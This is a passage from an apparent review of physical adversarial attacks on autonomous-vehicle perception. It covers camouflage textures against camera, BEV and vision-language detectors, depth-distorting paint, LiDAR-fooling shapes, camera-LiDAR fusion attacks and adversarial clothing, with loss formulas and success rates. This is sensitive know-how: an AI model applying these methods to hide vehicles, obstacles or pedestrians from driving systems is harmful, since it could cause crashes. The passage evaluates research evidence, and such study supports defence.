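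The researchers optimised the texture on 20,000 CARLA images and tested it at 2-degree steps around the car, at all eight heights. It reduced YOLOv3's average precision from 90% to 2%, and to 13% in level views. It reduced Faster R-CNN's from 96% to 15%, although the optimisation did not use that detector. Copying gradients to neighbouring texels contributed most. By itself, it lowered YOLOv3's average precision from 12% to 3%, whereas sorting and separating the views lowered it only to 9%.

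Lou and colleagues tested *R-PGA*, which relights the car and adds extra sampling of hard views, on 4,320 CARLA images covering 18 directions, ten heights, four distances and six kinds of weather. Averaged over six detectors, including the YOLOv3 model used for the optimisation, average precision fell from 0.61 to 0.07. The closest rival, a 2025 extension of RAUCA called RAUCA-E2E, reduced it to 0.13. *R-PGA*'s average rose to 0.13 without the separation of paint colour from lighting, and to 0.10 without the extra sampling of hard views.

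In the same test, the texture from gradient calibration reduced YOLOv3's average precision only to 0.12, a much weaker result than in its own paper. Three researchers worked on both papers, so careless use of the older method is unlikely to explain the difference. The newer test includes darkness, distances of up to 20 metres and cameras directly overhead, and YOLOv3's average precision was only 0.53 even on the plain car. Such differences in test conditions make success rates from different papers hard to compare, even when the detector is the same.

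### Detectors the attacker has not seen

Better rendering does not guarantee that an attack will transfer to other detectors. GLIP, a detector trained to match image regions with text, found the plain car with an average precision of 0.94 and still found the *R-PGA* car with 0.67. One remedy is to optimise the texture against several detectors at once, but their gradients can conflict, as gradients from different views do.

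Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization*, chose their detectors by measuring how much the detectors' gradients conflicted. They started with the two whose gradients agreed least, then kept adding the one that differed most from those already in the set. This gave them four detectors, YOLOv3, ConvNeXt, Swin-T and ViTDet, and a fifth added very little. A texture made with two similar detectors, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, transferred far worse than textures made with dissimilar pairs.

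The method, JMOF, lowers the detectors' confidence scores and flattens their internal response to the car. It combines the gradients separately in each small patch of the texture, because two detectors' gradients may align on the roof but conflict on the door. Within each patch, it rescales the gradients so that no detector dominates merely because its gradients are larger, and it gives more weight to those that still detect the car.

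Liu and colleagues optimised the texture at 60 places in CARLA and tested it at 20 others, from 36 directions, six heights and eight distances of up to 40 metres. They counted an attack as successful if the detector's confidence fell below 50%. The success rate was 77% on the four known detectors, 82% on unseen convolutional networks and 80% on unseen transformers. For comparison, Swin-T detected the plain car with an average precision of 94%. The higher success rates on unseen detectors are odd, but may be due to the selection, which favours unusual models; ConvNeXt in particular had resisted textures computed on a single detector. Without the part of the loss that flattens internal responses, the rates on unseen detectors dropped by 13 to 15 percentage points.

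Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026) worked from photographs, without a 3D model. In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, they trained an image generator to repaint a vehicle in a photo to look like its immediate surroundings, or like something that belongs in such a scene, such as grass or sky. The training preserves the vehicle's shading and penalises the detector's remaining confidence that a vehicle is present.

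The test used 400 photos from COCO, a public collection of everyday images, with one view of each vehicle. Faster R-CNN's average precision fell from 86% to 15% when the edits were modeled on the surroundings and to 17% when they were modeled on the scene. ViTDet's fell from 91% to 19% and 13%. The edits also affected other systems. Those computed on ViTDet cut YOLOv8's average precision from 91% to 40%, and multimodal language models' accuracy when asked whether a vehicle was present fell from 88% to 33%.

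These are strong transfer results, but each pattern is made for a single photo and has to work from only one angle. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not model 3D shape, materials or changes of viewpoint, so it does not produce a paint job that would work on a car as others drive past it. Their claim that the edits are stealthy is also only partly supported. In their survey, people chose this method's images over those of two rivals as the best match for the reference area in 53% of cases for surroundings and 85% for scenes, but a good match does not show that a person would overlook the vehicle.

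### Models that merge cameras or answer in words

Textures made for one camera do little against a model that merges six camera views. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, tested five such textures on BEVFormer, a bird's-eye-view detector from 2022. Its average precision was 0.62 for the plain car and between 0.56 and 0.59 for the car with textures from FCA, DTA, ACTIVE, RAUCA and CNCA (an earlier attack by the same team). The researchers used the textures as published instead of recomputing them for BEVFormer, which puts the older methods at a disadvantage.

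Their own attack, BEVCA, acts on the map that the model builds before it draws any boxes. CARLA renders each scene twice, once with the painted car and once without any car there. The loss is the average difference between the two maps:

L = mean of |B(painted car) − B(empty road)| over the map cells near the car

B stands for the features in each cell. If the difference reached zero, the map would be the same as for an empty road, and nothing computed from it could reveal the car. The comparison has to be restricted to cells near the car because the car affects only about 3% of the map. When the researchers averaged over the whole map, the car's effect was too diluted, and BEVFormer's average precision stayed at 0.61. Averaging over only the nearby cells reduced the precision to 0.19. Lowering the confidence score directly, as most earlier attacks do, reduced it only to 0.56.

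Lyu and colleagues used 2,500 six-camera scenes to compute the texture and 500 to test it. The models attacked in the main test differed slightly from the published ones. BEVFormer had been trained on real streets and detected the plain car in CARLA with an average precision of only 0.31, so the team first trained it on 500 simulated scenes. Without that training, the attack reduced average precision from 0.31 to 0.08. Average precision under attack also varied widely with bearing and distance, ranging from almost zero to 0.64 over 24 combinations. The highest value is no lower than the overall figure for a plain car.

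The texture transferred well to some variants of BEVFormer and poorly to others. A small version's score fell from 0.72 to 0.29, but the smallest version's fell only from 0.51 to 0.38. The texture also cut overlap scores by about half for three models that mark which parts of the map contain vehicles instead of drawing boxes.

Vision-language driving models pose another problem for an attacker, because they answer questions about the road in sentences and may have no confidence score to lower. In *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025) attacked Dolphins, a 2024 model of this kind. Their texture makes the model's internal features for the painted car as different as possible from those for the plain car, both in the image encoder and in the layer that passes the encoder's output to the language model. The attack therefore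 does not depend on the question.

The study used 6,000 CARLA images from combinations of two distances, three camera heights and eight directions. The attack succeeded in 78% of planning cases, 56% of prediction cases and 28% of perception cases, or 54% on average. RAUCA averaged 24%, and a random texture averaged zero. Yet the random texture changed the wording of the answers considerably. On a scale where 1 means identical text, similarity to the answers for the plain car fell to 0.60 with the random texture and 0.41 with the attack. A language model judge separated the two more clearly, scoring the random texture 8.2 out of 10 and the attack 4.3.

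The lowest camera in these tests pointed down at 22.5 degrees. At 10 metres from the car, a camera at that angle is nearly 4 metres above it, higher than the cameras on most vehicles. The attack was weakest at this angle. Kong and colleagues concede that the attack works mainly when the attacker has access to the model's internals, and they tested it only in simulation.

### Objects that seem farther away

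A texture can also make an object seem distant without hiding it. Monocular depth estimation uses a single camera image to predict the distance at every pixel, so it depends on appearance, which paint can change. Before 2024, physical attacks on these models used flat patches, which disturbed the depth map only locally and only from some angles. *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced 3D2Fool, an attack that covers the whole vehicle with a texture.

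The main part of its loss is the mean of

(1/D)²

over the image, counting only pixels on the vehicle, where D is the predicted distance. The loss shrinks as the vehicle recedes. A pixel at 10 metres contributes 0.01, one at 20 metres 0.0025 and one at 40 metres about 0.0006. Most of the gain therefore comes from moving the nearest-looking parts away, and the attack has little reason to push a pixel from 40 metres to 80.

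3D2Fool optimises a small square pattern and repeats it over the car's surface. During optimisation, it flips, rotates and randomly crops the repeated pattern so that the design doesn't depend on where it lands on a particular car. A second step adds glare, shadow, rain and fog to the rendered vehicle. The loss also includes the usual penalties for smoothness and printability. Zheng and colleagues found that the repetition step increased depth error more than the weather step did. The average error was 7.7 metres with neither step, 8.2 with weather alone, 11.1 with repetition alone and 12.8 with both.

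The optimisation used 8,400 CARLA images taken from 3 to 15 metres away, and the testing used 6,124. The four target models all date from 2023 or earlier. The table gives the average error over the vehicle and the share of its pixels with an error of more than 10 metres.

| Depth model | Error, plain car | Error, random texture | Error, 3D2Fool | Pixels more than 10 m off, 3D2Fool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
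| Monodepth2 | 1.3 m | 3.1 m | 12.8 m | 50% |
| Depthhints | 1.1 m | 2.8 m | 10.3 m | 41% |
| Manydepth | 0.8 m | 1.1 m | 6.8 m | 25% |
| Robustdepth | 0.1 m | 0.2 m | 2.2 m | 3% |

Robustdepth, the newest of the four models, was by far the hardest to fool, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to its training on images with simulated bad weather. On Monodepth2, sun and rain weakened the attack by less than 4% compared with cloudy weather. Fog strengthened it, because the model makes mistakes in fog anyway. The depth error exceeded 20 metres when the camera viewed the car from the side and was smaller from angles where little of the texture showed. It also declined once the camera was more than about 9 metres from the car.

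The researchers then put the same pattern on other objects, without recomputing it, and tested them against Monodepth2. The average depth error was 14.1 metres for a truck, 15.1 for a bus and 8.4 for a pedestrian. For the pedestrian, the error was 1.3 metres with no texture, 2.6 with a random one and 3.8 with the best of the older patch attacks, applied in the same way. At 50 km/h, a car covers 8.4 metres in 0.6 seconds, a substantial part of the time available for braking in a close encounter.

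This is one of the few results for a person in work that otherwise concerns vehicles, and it deserves some caution because it comes only from simulation and from the most vulnerable of the four models. The error exceeded 10 metres on 35% of the pedestrian's pixels, so much of the body may have stayed near its true place in the depth map. A planner that brakes for the nearest part of an object might still stop, whereas one that uses the average distance would react late. However, the pattern was optimised on cars, and one optimised for pedestrians might work better.

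For a physical test, the team stuck the texture on a 1:24 toy Tesla and took 300 photos with a phone. Monodepth2's average error was 10.2 metres outdoors and 10.7 metres indoors, compared with 1.1 and 1.2 metres for the plain toy. These errors are in the network's output metres and don't correspond to physical distances at the toy's scale, so the test shows only that the printed colours still mislead the model.

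JMOF later showed that one texture can affect detection and depth together. Liu and colleagues optimised the texture on Swin-T and DPT, a depth model. It cut Swin-T's average precision from 94% to 46%. A texture aimed only at detectors cut it to 41%, but the JMOF texture caused seven times as much depth error. Checking a camera system's detector against its depth estimate would add little protection if the same texture makes both fail.

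### What survives printing

Most of the physical evidence for these attacks comes from scale models. Gradient calibration, *R-PGA* and 3D2Fool used 1:24 model cars, and JMOF used a 1:18 model. Fang and colleagues photographed 3D-printed models with their edited images projected onto them, which clearly lowered the detector's confidence. Only Lyu and colleagues covered a full-size car, and Kong and colleagues did no physical testing.

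Lou and colleagues offer the broadest comparison of how textures perform in a simulator and in print. They printed six textures, stuck each on a toy Audi and took about 1,200 photos per texture. Besides those already described, the six include GRAC, a 2025 method that models how light interacts with the painted surface. The figures below are YOLOv3's average precision, and the percentages are the share of the plain car's score that remains.

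| Texture | In CARLA | Printed on a 1:24 car |
|---|---|---|
| Plain car | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| R-PGA | 0.02 (4%) | 0.28 (31%) |
| RAUCA-E2E | 0.11 (21%) | 0.35 (38%) |
| Gradient calibration | 0.12 (23%) | 0.56 (62%) |
| GRAC | 0.15 (29%) | 0.63 (69%) |
| ACTIVE | 0.19 (37%) | 0.33 (36%) |
| DTA | 0.35 (66%) | 0.83 (91%) |

*R-PGA* remains the best when printed, but it leads ACTIVE, a method three years older, by only 0.04. The loss from simulator to print also varies greatly by method. DTA hardly works when printed, while ACTIVE loses nothing, so the CARLA ranking poorly predicts the ranking in print. Another table in the same paper lists some of the rivals' CARLA scores under different methods, which makes the individual figures in that column uncertain. Under either table's scores, every texture except ACTIVE is weaker when printed.

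Lighting explains part of the loss. With the gradient calibration texture, YOLOv3 scored 0.23 in normal light, 0.64 in strong light and 0.82 in low light. With the texture from *R-PGA*, which was trained under varied lighting, the score stayed between 0.18 and 0.36. JMOF's success rate fell less, by about 10 percentage points, leaving it at 66% on its four known detectors, 73% on unseen convolutional networks and 71% on unseen transformers. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to differences between the CARLA scenes and the ones they photographed.

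A 1:24 toy car at 40 centimetres fills as much of the picture as a real car at 9.6 metres, so the camera resolves the pattern about equally well. But the toy cannot reproduce the motion blur of traffic, the dirt on a real door or the reflections of a whole street in real windows. The camera angle may matter even more. Lou and colleagues photographed their toys from 30 and 60 degrees above, and at a real distance of 10 metres, 30 degrees would put the camera 5 metres above the car. Liang and colleagues found camouflage weakest at low angles, both in CARLA and on their own printed toy, so the table probably overstates how well these textures would work against a following car's camera.

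The full-size test comes closer to real driving. Lyu and colleagues covered an Audi with their printed texture and built a rig with six cameras positioned as on the nuScenes car. They collected 150 samples each for plain paint, CNCA and BEVCA, from various directions and distances. The success rate is the share of cars that the model detected in plain paint but missed with the texture. BEVCA reached 50% on BEVFormer and 42% to 64% on three models it had not used. CNCA reached 29% to 43%.

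A failure rate of roughly half is serious for a car detector, but a miss in this test doesn't necessarily mean that the system detected nothing. The researchers counted a detection only if the predicted box overlapped the true one with an IoU of at least 0.5. If the predicted box for a 4.5-metre car is 1.5 metres too far forward, it only just meets that threshold, so a slightly larger error counts as a miss even though the map still shows a car. The test also scored samples separately, so it didn't measure how long a car stayed missing, which matters for planning.

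According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), Bill Swearingen and the video producer Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with a computer-generated pattern and drove it past a Flock camera in August 2026. Flock's cameras, which are in commercial use, read licence plates and let police search for vehicles. Swearingen, who wants to give people a way to avoid automated tracking, presented the test at the Def Con security conference and said, "We proved it was effective".

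Swearingen's method is a modern version of CAMOU's trial and error. A model generates a pattern, tests it against detection software, and adjusts it if the software still recognises the object. After about 31 million tests, Swearingen says, the model has produced patterns that defeat all 11 open-source detectors he tried, some of which are used in systems associated with Flock. That would be impressive transfer between detectors. But so far, the only evidence that the Yaris escaped the camera is his own statement. To assess that claim, an outsider would need to know how many times the car drove past, whether the same camera logged it without the wrap, and whether the software missed the car, its make or its plate.

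Even a confirmed success would provide little evidence about driving systems. A roadside camera captures a passing car briefly from a fixed position, and one missed detection is enough to keep the car out of the records. A self-driving car behind the Yaris would capture it in hundreds of frames as the distance and light changed, and its tracker could bridge short gaps between detections. If the self-driving car also had LiDAR, the pattern would hardly affect its measurements.

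## Object shapes that defeat LiDAR and sensor fusion

Paint hardly changes how long a laser pulse takes to return, so a LiDAR measures a camouflaged car almost as it would a plain one. Colour can affect the strength of the echo, which the sensor also records, but Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* that nobody had shown how to adapt patterns made for cameras in daylight to an invisible laser. Their attack, LiDAR-Adv, changes an object's shape instead.

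### From a surface to a confidence score

A LiDAR sensor sends each pulse in a fixed direction r. If the pulse hits something, the sensor records a point at t·r, where t is the distance to the first surface hit. An attacker who reshapes an object can move points nearer or farther along their beams and change which beams hit the object. But the attacker can't move a point sideways off its beam or place one where no beam passes.

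LiDAR-Adv targeted version 2.0 of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. Apollo sorts LiDAR points into a grid of vertical cells and describes each cell with eight values, including the number of points, their maximum and average height, and the strength of their echoes. A neural network then scores each cell by how likely it is to belong to an obstacle. The software groups cells that score above 0.5 and keeps a group only if its average confidence is above 0.1 and it contains more than three points.

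A small dent can change these numbers. Suppose the cells are 20 centimetres wide, one of them ends 10.20 metres from the sensor, and a point lies at 10.19 metres. Denting the surface by 2 centimetres moves the point to 10.21 metres, so the first cell loses a point and the next one gains it. If that point was the highest in the first cell, that cell's maximum height falls too.

The grid also makes the attack hard to compute. A dent of half a centimetre would leave every count unchanged, so the gradient is zero and gives the optimisation no direction to follow. LiDAR-Adv solves this with a "soft" count that divides each point between neighbouring cells. Along one axis, a cell's share of a point is

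1 − |u − c| / w

where u is the position of the point, c the centre of the cell and w its width. The point at 10.19 metres is 9 centimetres from the centre of its own cell and 11 from the centre of the next, so the cells get 0.55 and 0.45. After the 2-centimetre dent, these shares swap. Now every millimetre of movement changes the counts slightly, and the gradient can flow back to the mesh. In three dimensions, the software multiplies the shares along the three axes, which spreads each point over eight cells.

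The real software would count that point as 1 and 0, so a shape computed with soft counts might fail against it. Cao and colleagues reduced the difference by replacing the straight line with a steeper curve, which can be written as

½ − ½ tanh( μ (|u − c| / w − ½) )

The number μ sets the steepness. At μ = 10, the shares become 0.73 and 0.27. A higher μ brings the shares closer to the true count but makes the gradient vanish for points far from a cell boundary.

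In simulation, LiDAR-Adv hid a reshaped 50-centimetre box in 32 of 45 combinations of position and orientation, and a 75-centimetre box in 23. The larger box is harder to hide, presumably because more beams hit it. A black-box search, which mutates shapes at random and keeps the best, hid the smaller box in 28 combinations and the larger one in 16. LiDAR-Adv could also change an object's label, and it made Apollo report one object as a pedestrian.

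The team then 3D-printed an adversarial object and drove a car with a 64-beam LiDAR past it. Apollo missed the object in all 36 frames, but it also missed a plain box of the same size in 6 of 18 frames. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar test with a stronger control. Apollo 2.5 detected a plain 75-centimetre cube in 84 of 99 frames and the printed adversarial one in 1 of 108.

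### Rooftop cargo that hides a car

Hiding a box is easier than hiding a car, which returns many more points. Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, tried to do the latter with an object on the car's roof, where other traffic rarely blocks it from view. They began with a rounded mesh up to 1.4 metres across and deformed it to lower

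Σ −IoU(y*, y) · log(1 − s)

The sum covers every box y that the detector proposes near the car. Here s is the box's confidence score, and y* is the car's true box. A box with a score of 0.9 contributes 1.84 if its IoU with the car is 0.8, but only 0.46 if its IoU is 0.2. The attack therefore concentrates on the boxes that fit the car best. A smoothness penalty keeps the mesh from becoming spiky.

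The researchers computed one shape using 6,864 cars from KITTI, a public driving dataset, and tested it on 6,544 others by adding simulated points to the recorded scans. An attack succeeded if the detector found the car without the shape but missed it once the shape was added. The success rate was 77% for PIXOR, a detector that divides space into small cells, and 58% for PointPillars, which groups points into vertical columns. It was 32% for PointRCNN, which proposes a box from every point. A car close to the sensor produces so many points and proposals that the attack almost never suppressed them all.

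*Adversarial Obstacle Generation Against LiDAR-Based 3D Object Detection* (2024), which studied creation attacks, also found cell-based detectors more vulnerable than point-based ones. Its attack made PV-RCNN, which uses both cells and points, report a car from 20 simulated points, with an average success rate of 89%.

Transfer between the two detectors was uneven. The shape computed on PointPillars hid 55% of cars from PIXOR, but the one computed on PIXOR hid only 8% of cars from PointPillars.

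As in the full-size test of BEVCA, the detector may have found some of the "hidden" cars but misplaced them. Tu and colleagues counted a car as detected only if the IoU, measured from above, exceeded 0.7, so a box 0.8 metres too far forward on a 4.5-metre car counts as a miss.

Ordinary cargo also caused some misses. PIXOR missed 23% of the cars it had found before when they carried an unaltered couch on the roof, and 27% when they carried a canoe. Moving each object's surface by up to 3 centimetres and choosing the most effective placement raised these rates to 69% and 60%. When the researchers retrained PIXOR with random shapes on car roofs, the success rate of a newly computed object fell from 77% to 14%. Much of the weakness therefore seems to come from training data that rarely shows anything on a roof.

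More recently, researchers have looked for shapes that seem less strange. *OBJVanish* (2025) adjusts the text prompt given to a 3D object generator instead of moving the vertices of a mesh. Researchers have also begun trying to make pedestrians invisible to LiDAR.

### Fine detail between the beams

Tu and colleagues tested their objects only digitally. On a road, an object's finer details can fall between the laser beams. Beams 0.2 degrees apart are 17.5 centimetres apart at a distance of 50 metres, and the points where they land shift as the car approaches. In *AE-Morpher*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue that this is the main reason such objects fail in the physical world. The optimisation changes the corners of the mesh, but the beams mostly hit the faces between them. On a jagged surface, a beam that lands slightly off target can return a very different distance.

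AE-Morpher simplifies a finished adversarial object. It simulates scans from several distances to find which corners matter, discards the rest, and expands the important ones into flat areas facing the sensor. On these flat areas, a beam that lands slightly too high or low still returns nearly the intended distance. EOT leaves the scanning error as it is and searches for a shape that tolerates it.

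The researchers used Tu and colleagues' method to make 200 objects that each worked digitally at 15 metres, then placed them behind a car in a driving simulator. At that distance, 46% of the originals worked against PointPillars, compared with 84% of the simplified versions. Against PointRCNN, simplifying the objects raised the share from 58% to 80%. But only 41% of the simplified objects worked against PointPillars at 16 metres, and 52% at 10 metres. The gain was therefore largest at the distance the researchers had designed the objects for.

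They also tested five objects during a simulated approach from 20 metres to 2. Apollo 7.0, which uses PointPillars, missed the car in 71% of frames with the original objects and 86% with the simplified versions. The originals averaged 2.8 square metres seen from behind, about the size of the back of a car, so they could have worked partly by blocking the view. The simplified ones averaged only 0.9 square metres, which makes their success more convincing.

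In a physical test, Zhu and colleagues put an object on the roof of a Toyota and slowly moved a 16-beam LiDAR towards it from 12 metres away. PointPillars missed the car in 71% of frames, but consistently detected it with a plain board in the same place. In a daytime test with another car and the object on the boot lid, the miss rate was 81%. These results are stronger evidence than a digital test can provide, although the sensor moved slowly and had few beams. The researchers acknowledge that a car with several LiDARs might be harder to fool.

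### What a second sensor adds

A second sensor helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. Suppose paint hides a car from a camera in 90% of frames, and the LiDAR misses the car in 5% for unrelated reasons. Both miss it in 4.5% of frames, so a system that accepts a detection from either sensor would see the car in the other 95.5%. This protection works only if the attacker can't affect both sensors at once.

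It also depends on how the system combines them. With late fusion, fixed rules usually combine the two detectors' boxes, so the attacker has two separate scores to push down. With early fusion, one network receives the combined features

F = [ φ(image) ; ψ(points) ]

where φ and ψ are the parts of the network that process each sensor's data. The network learns how much weight to give each sensor, and nothing guarantees that clear LiDAR evidence will outweigh a misleading image.

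Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection*, tested this with a rooftop object whose shape and texture were both adversarial. One target, EPNet, learns to fuse camera and LiDAR features. The other, Frustum-PointNet, is a cascade in which a camera detector selects regions of the image and a second network examines only the LiDAR points in those regions. The table shows the share of previously detected cars that each model missed in KITTI scenes, again with an IoU threshold of 0.7.

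| Object on the roof | Frustum-PointNet (cascade) | EPNet (learned fusion) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey sphere | 24% | 5% |
| Adversarial shape only | 34% | 6% |
| Adversarial texture only | 43% | 49% |
| Both | 56% | 63% |

The EPNet results support both sides of the argument about redundancy. An adversarial shape had hardly more effect on EPNet than a plain sphere, whereas Tu and colleagues' shapes hid 32% of cars from PointRCNN, a similar model without a camera. The camera seems to have protected EPNet against the shape attack, although the two studies used objects of different sizes. But the camera also exposed EPNet to texture attacks, and texture alone hid about half the cars even though the LiDAR's view of them was almost normal.

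The cascade has a more obvious weakness, because if its camera detector misses a car, the second network never examines the LiDAR points there. The plain sphere alone caused almost a quarter of cars to go undetected, so the adversarial design does not account for the full 56%.

Such controls matter because this field has few common standards. In *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that few studies share their code or test set-ups, and that differences in hardware make comparisons unfair. They published a common framework and showed that an object computed in simulation also worked when it was printed and tested on a small car scanned by a real LiDAR. Their framework defines attack success as the relative fall in average precision. By that measure, the combined attack on EPNet would score 71% for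 cars of moderate difficulty, instead of 63%.

### One object for both camera and LiDAR

MSF-ADV, a 2021 attack by Cao, Wang and colleagues, targets late fusion. It changes only the shape of a single object on the road, such as a traffic cone, to affect both the camera and LiDAR data.

At each step, the software renders the same mesh as a point cloud and as an image, using the measured positions of the two sensors so that the views agree. It then lowers

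camera confidence + LiDAR confidence

averaged over different distances and rotations. The LiDAR half uses the steeper soft count from LiDAR-Adv. A limit on how far the surface can move keeps the object recognisable, and in a survey of 105 people, the adversarial cone seemed no more suspicious than an ordinary one.

The main test used 100 KITTI scenes for each type of object, with the object 7 metres ahead, which is about the braking distance at 25 mph. The team chose scenes in which the systems always detected the unaltered object. An attack succeeded only if both the camera detector and the LiDAR detector missed the object, so no rule for combining their bounding boxes could have recovered it. Across four pairs of detectors from Apollo and Autoware, another open-source driving system, the success rate was 100% for a traffic cone and a bench, and 91% to 97% for a child's toy car.

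Random changes of about the same size fooled both detectors in only 8% of scenes, so making a cone look damaged is not enough to hide it. A search without gradients reached 9%, which shows how much the attack depends on the soft count. Averaging over positions raised the share of trials in which both detectors missed the cone from about 80% to more than 95%, at distances from 5 to 35 metres. Toy cars computed for one pair of detectors fooled the other pairs about 75% of the time.

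The researchers no longer had their test vehicle when they wanted to test both sensors together, so they built a miniature road with a printed cone at 1:6.67 scale. They used a phone camera and a 16-beam LiDAR, and scaled up the LiDAR points to real-world size. The system detected a plain cone in 19 of 20 positions but missed the adversarial cone in 18. All the positions were equivalent to about 3 to 3.5 metres away on a real road, too close for a car at 25 mph to stop. The experiment therefore shows that the printed shape can fool both sensors at close range, but not that it would do so throughout a car's approach.

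The team simulated a car running Apollo 5.0 as it drove toward a cone at 30 km/h. The car hit the adversarial cone in all 100 runs and stopped for the ordinary cone in all 100. According to the logs, neither detector found the adversarial cone in any frame. This is strong evidence that using two different kinds of sensor does not by itself make a car safe. However, the attackers knew the details of both detectors, and the study did not test learned fusion.

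AE-Morpher provides some evidence from a newer version of Apollo and a much larger target. Zhu and colleagues shaped their object to fool Apollo 7.0's LiDAR detector and coloured its flat faces to fool the camera detector. In a simulated approach from 20 metres, the fused system missed the car in 76% of frames. In the earlier test against LiDAR alone, the rates for individual objects were 82% to 91%, so the camera seems to have helped only a little.

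### Radar and the gaps in the evidence

Radar might still detect an object that both camera and LiDAR miss. Cao, Wang and colleagues suggest adding it as a defence, but warn that changing an object's shape can also alter its radar echoes. They tested neither possibility. Khan and colleagues describe an attack by a different group, also led by a researcher named Zhu, that uses reflective objects to deceive camera, LiDAR and radar together. They list it as a white-box attack tested both in simulation and in the real world. Adding radar therefore does not rule out an attack, but a single white-box attack is weak evidence of how hard it would be to fool an unfamiliar system.

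Few researchers have studied such attacks. Khan and colleagues list only seven of 48 studies under sensor fusion in their table, and in their text they count six attacks on the fusion stage itself. Only three of the seven alter the readings of more than one sensor (camera, LiDAR or radar). Two of these are MSF-ADV and the attack on all three sensors, and the third is a later attack by Tu and colleagues. Of the other four, two interfere with GPS, one alters only camera images and one alters only LiDAR data.

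Many more papers recommend fusion as a defence than test it. Khan and colleagues count 16 that propose fusion-level defences, but find no empirical evidence in them that the proposed fusion would stop the attack. That evidence is needed because, as the EPNet results show, a fusion system can miss a car even when its LiDAR view of the car is almost undisturbed. Checks for disagreement between sensors might catch such a case, but not an object like the MSF-ADV cone, which both sensors miss.

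The evidence against sensor redundancy is also limited. MSF-ADV and AE-Morpher each had to fool only one camera and one LiDAR, paired with detectors from 2022 or earlier. Waymo's current robotaxis carry several cameras and LiDARs with overlapping views. An adversarial object would have to fool sensors at several positions at once as such a car approached, which neither study tested.

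## Attacks on pedestrian detection

Adversarial patterns are harder to make work on clothing than on a car body. A car body is rigid, whereas a shirt folds and stretches as its wearer walks, and the wearer can turn round, sit down or cross their arms over the pattern. Clothing also takes up less of the camera image. At 30 metres, in one of the nuScenes cameras, the back of a car covers about 3,900 pixels and a shirt front measuring 45 by 60 centimetres covers about 400.

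Researchers have hidden people from detectors in many experiments. Most of this work focused on surveillance cameras or drones and tested people a few metres away, whereas a car has to detect a pedestrian at a much greater distance.

### From a sheet of paper to a whole outfit

The early studies attacked detectors that are now outdated, such as YOLOv2, from 2016. In 2019 Thys and colleagues computed a patch that could hide a person from the detector when printed on paper and held in front of the body. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, tried patterns on posters and clothes and measured how well the patterns transferred between detectors. *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020) reports an average success rate of 94% for six printed cloaks, with the wearer 3 metres from the camera. As a control, the researchers also printed unoptimised pictures of leaves and apples, and concluded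 that the optimisation was necessary.

An adversarial patch computed for flat paper distorts on wrinkled cloth. Xu and colleagues' adversarial T-shirt (2020) allowed for this with thin-plate-spline warping, which smoothly bends a flat image so that chosen points move to where they would lie on creased cloth. But warping a flat image can't show how the shirt would look from the side. Zhu, Huang and colleagues note in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) that the T-shirt works only from the front.

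In *Can 3D Adversarial Logos Cloak Humans?* (2020), Wang, Zhou and colleagues moved an adversarial pattern onto 3D meshes of the human body. They used differentiable rendering to update a single logo on several bodies at once. In their examples, the logo hid people from YOLOv2 over a range of 20 degrees, a small part of the full circle a pedestrian can turn through.

### Repeating the pattern

A single adversarial patch on the chest stops working when an arm covers it or the wearer turns away. AdvTexture (2022) therefore used a pattern that could repeat over the whole garment, so that any large enough visible area would contain a piece that can fool the detector.

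In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) measured how much repeating a pattern adds to its effect. They rendered a person in front of nuScenes street scenes in sun, rain, dusk and darkness, and measured how often YOLOv5 missed the person. The table gives this rate for five earlier patterns.

| Pattern | Original version | Repeated over all the clothes |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch (2019) | 12.6% | 62.1% |
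| NatPatch (2021) | 37.7% | 66.7% |
| AdvTexture (2022) | 39.1% | 96.9% |
| T-SEA (2023) | 41.2% | 94.6% |
| AdvReal (2026) | 72.5% | 97.2% |

Random, unoptimised camouflage hid 12.8% of the people from the detector, and the single 2019 patch did no better. Repeating the patch without changing its design raised its success rate by about 50 percentage points.

AdvTiles, the paper's own method, reached 97.5%, almost the same as the repeated AdvReal pattern. Its advantage is that it looks like ordinary camouflage. AdvCaT, an earlier attack with a camouflage look, hid 73.6%.

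AdvTiles builds the fabric from a set of small tiles and optimises both the tiles and their arrangement. Choosing a tile is a yes-or-no decision, which has no useful gradient. The method therefore gives every candidate tile a score for each place in the grid and turns the scores into probabilities:

P = softmax((Z + g) / τ)

Z contains the scores, g is random noise that varies which tiles are tried during the search, and τ controls how strongly the highest score dominates. Suppose two tiles have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The rendered shirt shows only the first tile, but the software calculates the gradient as if the fabric were a blend of both. The gradient therefore indicates whether a little more of the second tile would lower the detector's confidence.

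Repeating an adversarial pattern leaves visible seams between the copies. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) routes these seams through parts of the pattern where a change hardly affects the detector. Joining the copies with the standard method from computer graphics made the seams less visible but stopped the attack from working.

A detector that misses a person can also output false "person" boxes. The original AdvReal pattern hid 72.5% of people from YOLOv5, and only 24.3% of the "person" boxes it still output were correct, which works out at almost one false person per image over the 1,216 test images. A false box on or beside the real pedestrian could still make a car brake. The same calculation for AdvTiles gives roughly one false person per 13 images, although the figure varied considerably between runs.

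### Walking bodies and moving cloth

To optimise a pattern for someone who walks, researchers need a body that they can pose. The usual choice is SMPL, a body model from 2015, or its successor SMPL-X, which also has movable hands and a face. The model is a function

mesh = M(β, θ)

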